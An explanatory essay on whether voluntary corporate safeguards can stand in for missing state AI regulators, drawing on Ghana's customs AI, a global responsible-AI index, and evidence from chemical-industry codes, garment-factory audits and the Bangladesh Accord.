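# Can voluntary corporate AI safeguards substitute for absent state oversight?

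## What does a state regulator do, and where is there none for AI?

State oversight of artificial intelligence is a public body's power to set rules for AI systems, find breaches, punish them and order a remedy. Using that power requires staff, money, skills, access to the systems and legal authority, together called supervisory capacity. Many countries where people use AI have little of this capacity, and the companies that build the systems are mostly based abroad. Writers on the subject distinguish the host state, where people use a product, from the home state, where its maker has its headquarters. In a host state without a working regulator, people often depend on voluntary safeguards, which are rules or practices that a company adopts without a law requiring them. Buyers of clothes, timber and coffee have relied on private codes and certificates for decades, so the question of whether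 such safeguards can do a regulator's work is older than AI.

Since February 2026, the Ghana Revenue Authority has used software called Publican AI at the port of Tema, according to Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (allAfrica, 2026). The software reads import declarations, compares the declared values with global trade databases and flags anomalies before the goods clear customs. Within weeks, customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis. However, traders cannot tell how customs values are determined. Disputes go to a secretariat in Accra that sits twice a week, so an importer whose goods are flagged on a Monday waits until Thursday for a hearing. In April, freight forwarders and trade bodies went on strike, complaining that there was no working appeals mechanism.

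Ghana had no public body specifically responsible for inspecting such software. At the end of April, Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, reported in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026) that the Responsible AI Office in Ghana's AI strategy still did not exist. The legal basis was also missing, as the communications minister said that month that his ministry was still working on an Emerging Technologies Bill, according to GNA's *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* (2026).

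### The five jobs of oversight

Someone has to set the rule, which for Publican AI could be a limit on the share of wrong valuations or a duty to tell importers which comparison the software used against them.

Somebody then has to find breaches, which requires access. An official would need to demand records, run test declarations through the system and compare the results with what is in the containers. A trader sees only their own case and cannot tell whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern.

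Punishment may be a fine, a lost licence or an order to switch the system off. Remedy is a separate job, because a fine goes to the treasury and does not repay the importer who paid too much duty. A remedy releases the goods, refunds the money or overturns the decision. The secretariat in Accra attempts to provide remedies, but it is slow.

A regulator's last job is to answer to the public, through parliament, the courts and the press, for what it inspected and what it let pass, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners and customers. At Tema the operator is itself a public agency, but it collects more money when a valuation goes up, which is a good reason for somebody else to check it.

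### What companies offer instead

Private regulation means standards that companies, industry bodies or non-governmental groups write and police themselves. In AI it takes a few forms, each meant to do some of the five jobs.

| Safeguard | What it is | Jobs it attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | A company's or industry's written standards for itself or its suppliers | Sets a rule |
| Usage policy | The developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with its AI model | Sets a rule for customers; finds breaches if the developer monitors use; punishes by closing accounts |
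| Safety framework | A developer's published plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results | Sets a rule for the developer; looks for dangers; answers to the public as far as the developer publishes its results |
| Audit | A check of conduct or of a system against a standard | Finds breaches |
| Certificate | A certifying body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard | Reports a finding to buyers and the public; punishes, mildly, if the certifier withdraws it |

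None of the instruments in the right-hand column requires a developer to provide a remedy, though it may choose to compensate someone who is harmed. A usage policy is a contract between the developer and its customer, and a person on whom the customer uses the system is normally not a party to it.

Audits differ in who does the checking. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself, as when a developer's own staff try to make its model misbehave. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a stake in the result, such as a bank that tests a vendor's credit-scoring tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent, although few qualified auditors are available for AI. AI assurance is a wider term for all the ways of assessing whether a system is trustworthy and communicating the result, including audits and certificates.

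### Four ways to have no oversight

A country may have no AI law. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, all of them soft law, which sets aims without creating legal duties. Bills were pending in Nigeria and Kenya. Nigeria's main bill sets penalties and lists ethical principles, but it does not grade AI systems by risk as the European Union's AI Act does, and Okolo and Raji judged that it lacks the technical detail to be effective.

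Other places have an AI law but lack the staff to enforce it. Even in the EU, which has an AI Office of around 140 people, Chowdhury and Das note that only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated national enforcement bodies, a step due by August 2025.

A state may also be able to regulate AI but prefer not to. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, in which Adams, Adeleke and colleagues scored 135 governments, links weak AI rules in poorer countries to the wish to attract investment and secure infrastructure that powerful technology companies dominate. Companies can also influence policy as it is drafted. Google, which sells cloud services, committed $2.1 million to the development of Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and according to Chowdhury and Das, a Google report recommending "cloud-first" adoption explicitly guided the text. This doesn't prove that Nigerian officials would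 refuse to act against Google, but it shows how a government can become unwilling to regulate a company before any case arises.

Finally, the state itself may misuse AI. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 of the 135 countries that governments had deployed AI systems with unacceptable risks for human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, which identifies people in bulk by their faces or other bodily features. The 35 include Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and Bangladesh, as well as Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Open countries may be over-represented, since researchers can only record what journalists and civic groups are free to uncover. Where a government misuses AI, giving the state more staff does not necessarily protect people better, and a foreign developer's refusal to serve a police force could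 protect them more than a new ministry would.

These situations overlap. Bangladesh has a new AI policy, few specialists to carry it out and a place among the 35.

In a country without an AI regulator, criminal, consumer and data protection law may still apply to AI systems, whether or not its drafters had them in mind. Adams and colleagues point out that Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets individuals ask for human intervention. Bangladesh's 2025 Cyber Security Ordinance makes it a crime to create or broadcast certain harmful content with digital tools, and explicitly mentions AI. Indonesia acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, even though it did not have the AI ethics council it had planned. General law has gaps, though. Data protection law concerns personal data, so it largely doesn't address whether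 software has priced a container of shoes correctly.

### How wide the gap is

The Index is the broadest measurement available. Adams and colleagues worked with one researcher in each of its 135 countries and collected 68,138 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025. They scored each country from 0 to 100, with 60 per cent of the score based on government policy and its implementation, 30 per cent on background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10 per cent on civil society activity. They then deducted points for government misuse.

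The average score is 35. Developed economies (the Index's "Global North") average 55, and developing economies (its "Global South") average 27. Africa averages 22, the lowest of any region, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, an announcement by the Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind the Index.

Frameworks in the Global South cover more topics than before, but most of the growth was soft law. Between the first edition, published in 2024, and the second, the average number of topics that a country's frameworks covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. Adams and colleagues classed 78 per cent of the South's framework cases as non-binding, against 42 per cent of the North's. A "case" is one policy area that a framework covers in one country, so a single broad law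 counts many times. That helps to explain why the EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceable coverage since the first edition. The whole Global South accounts for nine.

There was evidence that a framework had been put into practice in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. These figures overstate the extent of oversight, because a workshop counts as implementation. Among the 104 countries with some active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops, 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Only 18 per cent of countries have frameworks that require disclosure of the algorithms government uses, the weakest result among all the policy topics.

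### Four offices on paper

Rwanda is the case to follow because it has moved furthest. In *The National AI Policy* (2023), its Ministry of ICT and Innovation recommended opening a Responsible AI Office within the policy's first year to coordinate the work and monitor progress. The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, put the policy's cost at $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million (about 1.6 per cent) already had funding or a budget line. Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that the office had yet to open. CoinGeek's *Rwanda pushes for safe and responsible AI development* reports that the ministry was already setting up a national AI office, though this may have been a team inside the ministry.

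On 8 June 2026 Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, the ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, calls it "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development". Its mandate covers ethics and safety alongside research, skills, industry growth and commercialisation. Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy* adds that the agency will monitor and evaluate projects under the national policy. Neither account mentions a power to enter a company's premises, demand its records or fine it.

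President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October, allAfrica reported in *Rwanda* (2026). The new chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme for spreading AI applications. Money has been easier to find for that kind of work. The Gates Foundation first committed $7.5 million to the Hub over three years, and The New Times reports in *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* that the sum has since more than doubled. An agency whose success depends on getting AI into use will not find it easy to stop a harmful system.

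Moses Mugisha argues in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that regulators cannot demand explanations of systems they do not understand, and that Rwanda's 2023 AI policy, with roughly 70 per cent of its substance on skills, deliberately put learning before rules. This order is sensible if the learning leads to a regulator. Until Rwanda has one, its people must rely on general law and developers' promises.

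Ghana's national AI strategy dates from 2023, but the Cabinet approved it only in February 2026. President John Mahama launched it on 24 April and promised that Ghana would not remain a passive consumer of new technology, according to the Ministry of Communication's *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026). ModernGhana's *President unveils 270m National AI Strategy* reports that Jerry John Kponyo, a professor who helped to develop the strategy, said an independent Responsible AI Authority would follow within the first year, along with an AI office under the ministry. Counted from the launch, that deadline is April 2027. In July 2026 the government responded to doubts about implementation by committing to a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026).

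Indonesia launched its AI strategy, which runs to 2045, in 2020. Chowdhury and Das found that the AI Ethics Council it called for did not exist in April 2026, and that the country had begun using facial recognition in law enforcement without a legal framework. Bangladesh has the most elaborate design of the four, with seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with court-like powers. Chowdhury and Das, who spent a decade in Bangladesh's bureaucracy, expect its proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning.

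They conclude that the gap is structural and has nothing to do with political will. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, disputes that kind of explanation in a foreword to the Index. He thinks these governments lack bargaining power, since they must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot replace. African data in the Global Center on AI Governance announcement suggest that both explanations are partly right. Implementation reached 65.5 per cent for frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20.5 per cent for those on ethics and sustainability. A general shortage of money and officials would hold back both, but a training course is easier to run than an inspection and does not upset suppliers.

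### Substitute or complement

The gain from a private safeguard is how much better protected people are with it than without it, at a given strength of state oversight. The safeguard is a substitute for the state to the extent that this gain is large where the state is absent, and a complement if the gain grows as state oversight gets stronger.

A voluntary scheme can both partly substitute for state oversight and complement it. Suppose a safety code cuts serious accidents by a tenth where no inspector ever visits, and by a third where inspectors come every year. If the code had no effect without inspectors, it would be a pure complement, and it would fail in the countries that have nothing else to rely on.

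The Index roughly estimates s for 135 countries but does not estimate G, because Adams and colleagues excluded the conduct of AI companies. The longest record for G comes from industries that wrote private codes well before anyone wrote one for AI.

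## Why would a company keep a promise no state enforces?

A company that keeps a voluntary safeguard has to keep staffing it, launch products more slowly and lose some customers, and it can drop the safeguard at any time. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while people are using them, self-regulation in the AI industry rests on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure rather than government action. These pressures keep a safeguard in place only if dropping it would hurt the company more than keeping it.

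### The company's calculation

Call the yearly cost of the safeguard C. Dropping it exposes the company to a chance p that somebody finds out during the year, and to a loss L if they do. Some safeguards also bring in money directly, for example from customers who will pay more for a safer product. Call that gain B. A company that cares only about money keeps the safeguard if

p × L + B > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer earns $10 million a year in a country, and a safeguard there (testers who speak the local languages, and a complaints desk) costs $2 million. The safeguard attracts cautious customers worth $0.5 million. If the developer drops it and the press finds out, some customers leave and the developer loses $3 million. If the government can credibly threaten to shut the developer out of the market for a year, the developer risks losing the full $10 million.

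| Threat (invented figures, millions of dollars) | Chance of discovery | Loss | Expected loss plus commercial gain | Safeguard costing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 20% | 3 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | Dropped |
| A year's exclusion | 20% | 10 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Kept |
| A year's exclusion | 10% | 10 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Dropped |

The threat of exclusion works only while the chance of discovery is above 15 per cent. If the exclusion lasts three years, 5 per cent is enough, so a state with few inspectors can partly compensate with a heavier penalty, if the developer believes the threat. The size of the market also limits the threat. If the country were worth only 1 million a year to the developer, it would leave rather than spend 2 million on a safeguard. Small countries have more leverage when they act together, or when the developer builds the safeguard once for every market and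 the local cost is close to zero.

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied firms in China certified under ISO standards, which are international standards for how a firm manages matters such as quality or pollution. It found that how far a certified firm complied depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, what sanctions it expected from them, and its own capabilities.

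The inequality leaves out conscience and error. Some managers keep a promise because they think it is the right thing to do. Others misjudge p. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the distortions in the frontier AI industry, which has many young, venture-funded companies.

### Who can make the company pay

Customers and investors punish a company hard for misconduct when they are the victims. The finance researchers Armour, Mayer and Polo studied cases brought by Britain's financial regulators, which between 2001 and 2011 announced each case only once, after establishing misconduct and setting the penalty. Their VoxEU article, *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, reports that when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the fall in the company's share price was on average nine times the size of the penalty.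 When the victims did not trade with the company, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

Pollution shows a similar pattern. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated an older American study with newer data. Share prices fell when news of a violation came out, but the paper found no significant reputational penalty in either period. In the British cases, a regulator found the misconduct and told the market about it. A country without a regulator would need someone else to supply p.

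Insurers could raise L in advance by charging careless companies more. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of American commercial property owners who fitted new roofs to bring down their higher premiums. They want insurance, audits, buyers' standards and investors' checks to create similar incentives for AI companies, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more cautious. Insurance also gives the insured company a reason to take less care, which the insurer has to outweigh through pricing, monitoring and conditions on cover. Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophes, where a company may not own enough to pay for the harm it causes, but expects that lawmakers will have to intervene before insurers take on this role. Because insurers set premiums based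 on the claims they expect to pay, careless conduct may not raise premiums where courts rarely award damages.

Journalists and campaigners mostly help enforce promises by finding breaches and telling the people who can punish them. Staff often learn of breaches first, and they can object, leak or leave. That threat is serious for a company whose engineers are hard to replace, but it depends on employees knowing and caring about harm that may happen on another continent.

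A company's home state can punish it for what it does abroad. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. But most safety law applies only within a country's borders. American air pollution law, for example, does not cover an American company's plant in India.

The last loss a company may fear is the cost of future regulation. If an industry expects strict regulation after the next scandal, a voluntary code may be cheaper. The American chemical industry set up its code, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public trust in the industry collapsed. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, cites Givel, who used the trade association's once confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort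 to stave off regulation. The wish to avoid regulation can still produce real safeguards, as long as lawmakers can tell whether the industry is keeping its word. But a company has no such motive if it doubts that the host state could ever pass or enforce strict regulation.

### Free riding, and joining to hide

Companies often make promises together because outsiders blame them as a group. Polls in the 1980s showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent over the decade. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

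The calculation for a single company leaves out the incentive to free ride on other companies' safeguards. Imagine ten equal companies (again, the figures are invented). Each can adopt a safeguard that costs it 2 million and adds 5 million to the value of the whole industry's reputation, of which its own share is 0.5 million. If all ten adopt it, each comes out 3 million ahead. But a company that quietly stops saves 2 million and loses only 0.5 million, so each has a reason to stop and let the others pay. A company with more than 40 per cent of the industry would pay for the safeguard even if nobody else did, which is one reason the largest companies tend to lead such schemes.

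Competition weakens a company's incentive to keep a safety promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when one frontier AI laboratory has weaker safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Trout worries about the AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident. Because such an accident would damage every developer's reputation, preventing it is worth more to the industry as a whole than any single developer has reason to spend.

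A trade association can require members to follow its code, but Nash, who studied such codes, observes that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how a shared code can become a "smoke screen" for the firms that do join. Without a code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the bad ones. A common code hides those differences, and after an accident a member can cite it as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Bad firms therefore have more to gain from joining than good ones, and less reason to improve once they have joined. The code no longer hides them once outsiders can measure what each firm does.

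### The case for private codes

Even so, private codes have advantages, and these are largest where the state is weakest. A company can change its own rules in a day, whereas Ghana's AI strategy took from 2023 to 2026 to reach Cabinet approval. Companies also know their own processes. The six codes of Responsible Care contain more than 100 management practices, which an understaffed ministry could hardly have written, and the association held thousands of meetings a year at which members could compare problems and solutions. A company's rule can also apply in every country where it operates, without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

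A company may keep a promise without the threat of punishment. If a firm pollutes because it does not know a cheaper way to run its plant, a code that spreads that knowledge will help it. King and Lenox also take seriously the idea that membership in a voluntary program changes what managers regard as normal. But companies can revise their commitments as quickly as they make them, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists unilateral revision among the weaknesses of AI laboratories' commitments.

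### Where safeguards should hold

If the inequality is roughly right, safeguards should hold best where they also serve the company, because B does not depend on anybody checking. They should weaken when the victims are poor, since poor people buy little and seldom sue, when the victims live far from the company's investors and the reporters who cover it, and when the victims are not customers and so have no business to withdraw. These predictions are relevant to Publican AI, the customs software at the port of Tema. Its vendor's customer is the revenue authority, and an importer who pays too much duty cannot switch to another product.

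A direct gain is not always enough to persuade a company to act voluntarily. In a joint project with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, the chemical company Dow cut toxic emissions by 37 per cent and saved $5.6 million a year. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the group then approached 65 other firms and none accepted. Perhaps the firms expected smaller savings, or their managers had other priorities.

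### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is a good test because it was ambitious and had almost no penalties. A board member of the association that ran it described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members had to adopt the codes, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress in a yearly report signed by the chief executive. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

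King and Lenox compared members with other firms using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

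Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as the free-riding argument implies. So were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members then improved slightly more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They found no sign that the programme had helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but improvement sped up mainly among non-members, whose yearly rate rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with less than 2 for members.

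Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. In the published version of their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they corrected for this with instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not directly affect a plant's emissions. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while pollution across all plants fell by an average of 4 per cent a year.

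The same researchers got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With the same members and the same lack of penalties, the programme reduced accidents, which can wreck a company's own equipment and stop its production, but not toxic releases, which mostly harm the neighbours.

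The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations ran a similar scheme for the American nuclear industry, and King and Lenox cite research that judged it highly successful. It had fewer members, and state regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice it gave the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. In a later article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial checks on compliance also seem necessary. Responsible Care moved towards such checks by making third-party certification compulsory from 2005 (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, *Third-Party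 Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019), though auditors have incentives of their own.

Outside the United States the programme was often looser. In many countries, companies could join the chemical industry's association without taking part, and programmes in developing countries were less complete, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance. Researchers there would also have struggled to repeat King and Lenox's work, which was possible only because American law requires plants to publish their emissions.

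### Self-policing under surveillance

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises that companies made directly to a regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them and promise to prevent a repeat. Short and Toffel followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003, and asked which of the plants that had committed to self-policing later complied better.

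Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. That fits the inequality, since surveillance raises p. Watching competitors also eases the free-rider problem, because managers who spend money on compliance know their rivals are under the same pressure.

A further result fits less well. Plants were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. One explanation is that a threat weakens managers' own wish to comply. Another is that a threatened company signs to make the threat go away, after which p is no higher than before. Under either explanation, a regulator with few staff would do better to keep up modest, regular inspections than to threaten a company into a promise and then leave it alone.

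Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful for organisations that already want to comply but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Where no inspector visits, monitoring falls to others who have a reason to do it, which in the clothing trade meant foreign brands.

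## Did private codes make factories safer where inspection was weak?

Clothing brands own few of the factories that make their clothes. They buy from contractors, usually on short contracts, and many of these contractors work in countries where labour inspections are rare. When campaigners exposed child labour and unpaid wages in the 1990s, brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and sent people to check that they complied. According to *A Review of Private Regulation* (Esbenshade, 2012), tens of thousands of factories had worked under such codes for a decade or more by 2012.

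Private monitoring emerged in Los Angeles in 1992, as part of a programme in which the US Department of Labor penalised brands whose contractors broke the law. Esbenshade cites research by David Weil showing that monitoring could raise compliance under that programme. Student campaigns, lawsuits and bad publicity then pushed brands to extend monitoring to countries where no labour department was likely to penalise them.

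### Nike's own records

Nike wrote its code in 1992, and by the mid-2000s it had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries. It gave its audit records to researchers, and *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used them to study more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005.

Nike's own specialists carried out the more thorough of its two supplier assessments, an announced audit that took about 48 hours over several days and scored more than 80 items on hiring, pay and the treatment of workers. The 575 factories audited averaged 65 out of 100, with scores from about 20 to 90, and factories in countries with a stronger rule of law tended to score higher. Nike audited 117 of the factories a second time, and their average rose from 64 to 70.

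The other measure was a grade from A to D, which the local compliance manager based on every audit and visit. Locke and colleagues compared the first and last grades of 763 factories. The grade rose in 22 per cent, stayed the same in 42 per cent and fell in 36 per cent.

Several things could explain why the score rose while the grades stagnated. The long audit relied heavily on documents, so factories may have learned to keep better paperwork and coach their workers, while Nike's local managers still saw what happened on the factory floor. Some managers told the researchers as much. But Nike also became more demanding over these years, which could have lowered the grades of factories that had not changed. The data therefore don't prove that conditions got worse, but they make it hard to believe that years of monitoring had brought large improvements, especially since the figures came from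 Nike, which had an interest in showing them.

Factories scored higher if Nike's staff visited them often, and this held when Locke and colleagues counted only visits by production and quality staff, leaving out compliance staff. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) suggests why. It followed more than 300 Nike clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries as some of them adopted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that cuts waste and gives trained workers more responsibility. Breaches of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points, but health and safety did not improve. A factory that has trained its workers loses money when they leave, so it has a commercial reason to pay them properly. It has less commercial reason to keep fire exits clear, because doing so brings the owner no return unless there is a fire.

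### What audits found and what they missed

Audits worked better for some rights than for others. One evaluation that Esbenshade reviews covered 23 workplaces, spread across four countries, that supplied members of the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, unions and charities. The evaluation found progress on health and safety, legally required wages and working hours, but none on harsh treatment, insecure jobs, discrimination, or the rights to join a union and bargain collectively.

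An auditor can count fire extinguishers and compare a payslip with the legal minimum in an afternoon. It is much harder to establish that a manager sacked somebody for talking to a union, because the manager will give another reason, the person has already left, and the remaining workers may be afraid to speak inside the factory. Esbenshade reports that monitors who did not depend on brands for their fees could interview workers elsewhere and were much more likely to find violations of the right to organise. In Malaysia, many codes did not cover the confiscation of migrant workers' passports or their overcrowded dormitories at all.

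Finding a breach also changes little if it has no consequences. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) describes a study of the clothing company Gap in which a failing audit grade improved a supplier's compliance if it came with a threat to cut orders. Most brands were badly placed to make that threat because they rarely bought most of a factory's output, and several brands might audit the same factory against different rules. Some suppliers told Locke's team that they moved their fire extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming.

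Brands also pushed in the opposite direction by paying less for clothes. Anner, Bair and Blasi (2012), in *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains*, calculated that the price of clothes entering the United States, per square metre and after inflation, fell by 48 per cent between 1989 and 2010. Over the same years the average score for workers' rights in the 20 largest exporting countries fell from 1.33 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 2. Anner and colleagues argue that the price squeeze is the main cause of the abuses, because labour is one of the few costs that a contractor controls. The two declines are weak evidence of cause, and the score measures how far governments respect workers' rights, not what a given factory does. But the mechanism is plausible, because a contractor that is paid less each year has to find the money for the safer building a brand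 demands somewhere else.

Esbenshade concluded that codes and monitoring had brought minimal change and could not substitute for state enforcement or workers' own organisations. Business scholars were more hopeful, and some had found reductions in child labour. Neither group wrote much about whether factory buildings were structurally safe.

### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a textile factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, according to *RSC*, a notice from the International Accord, a safety body that brands and unions later founded. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard published by the American organisation Social Accountability International. It covers pay, hours, child labour, and health and safety, including fire protection. Locked exits and barred windows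 trapped many of the workers. A Pakistani court later ruled that arsonists had started the fire, but the exits and windows were hazards regardless of the cause, and they fell within the certificate's scope.

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Greater Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories. On 23 April 2013, cracks were visible in its walls. Workers raised the alarm but were told the building was safe. It collapsed the next morning, killing 1,134 people, most of them women, according to *Thirteen years on* (2026) by IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions.

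Auditors had checked at least two of the factories in the building for Western buyers. These were social audits, in which an auditor reads wage and time records, talks to workers and walks through the factory looking for visible hazards such as blocked exits. Social auditors are not structural engineers, and the codes did not require anyone to test the columns or compare the building with its permit. A factory could therefore have honestly passed every item in a building that was about to fall.

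A longer checklist would have helped in Dhaka but not at Ali Enterprises, where the standard already covered the hazard and the certifier missed it or let it pass.

Both disasters also involved the right to organise, which audits were worst at protecting. Workers at Rana Plaza had seen the cracks but had no union strong enough to help them stay outside. Boudreau reports that many observers directly linked the disasters of 2012 and 2013 to workers' inability to organise and hold their employers to account. The two disasters were not isolated cases. In the year before the Rana Plaza collapse, labour organisations counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in Bangladesh's clothing industry.

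### A contract with unions

Brand labels in the rubble made it hard for the buyers to deny their connection to the building. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, describes reputational pressure so intense that many retailers agreed to a legally binding deal to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on making their suppliers' factories safer. This deal, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, took effect in May 2013 between 43 brands from 13 countries and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. By July 2015 the number of brands had reached 220, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

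The Accord had a precedent in the American clothing trade. For much of the twentieth century, the women's garment workers' union signed "jobbers agreements" with the firms that bought from contractors. These agreements fixed a fair price for the contractor, kept orders stable and made the buyer liable for some labour costs. Anner and colleagues credit them with dramatically improving wages and conditions, and proposed reviving the principle in August 2012, a month before the Karachi fire. The Accord also bound buyers to unions by contract, but it did not fix prices.

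It worked in five steps.

1. Each brand gave the Accord a list of its suppliers in Bangladesh. Engineers employed or hired by the Accord inspected every factory for structural, electrical and fire hazards.
2. The Accord published the inspection reports under the factory's name, so that unions, journalists and other buyers could read them.
3. The factory, its buyers and the Accord agreed on a repair plan with a deadline for each hazard. The brands had to make sure that the factory could afford the work, and workers were to keep their pay while a factory closed for repairs.
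4. If a factory fell behind, the Accord sent warnings. If the warnings failed, every signatory had to stop buying from the factory.
5. If a union believed that a brand was neglecting its own duties, it could take the complaint to a committee of brands and unions, and from there to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

The fourth step addressed a single brand's limited leverage over a factory. A company that buys a tenth of a factory's output can threaten only a tenth of its income, but the Accord's members could together threaten most of it. This raised the factory owner's loss L, and the published reports raised the chance p that somebody would notice a missed deadline.

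The fifth step likewise constrained the brands. Joining was voluntary, but a brand that had joined could no longer drop the safeguard whenever it became expensive. The unions used the arbitration clause, and in 2018 one brand settled a case for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Arbitration also depended indirectly on state power, since a ruling in the unions' favour mattered only because courts in Germany, Britain or Sweden would enforce it. This made the weakness of Bangladesh's own courts less important.

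The contract also gave workers the right to refuse unsafe work, report hazards without reprisal and join a union, according to UNI Global Union's *Workers' Rights International Accord*. On paper, a worker who saw cracks in a wall could now stay outside without losing the job.

### The companies' alternative

Several American retailers refused to sign the agreement. Boudreau attributes this to the unions' part in it and its binding arbitration clause. The retailers instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. It covered between 600 and 700 factories and 1.21 million workers.

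| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and two global union federations | 29 retailers and clothing companies |
| Factory that fails to repair | Loses the orders of every signatory | Loses the orders of every member |
| Brand that neglects its duties | Unions can take it to arbitration | Unions cannot bring a case |
| After the first five years | Brands and unions renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | Closed at the end of 2018; 22 members joined a successor, Nirapon |

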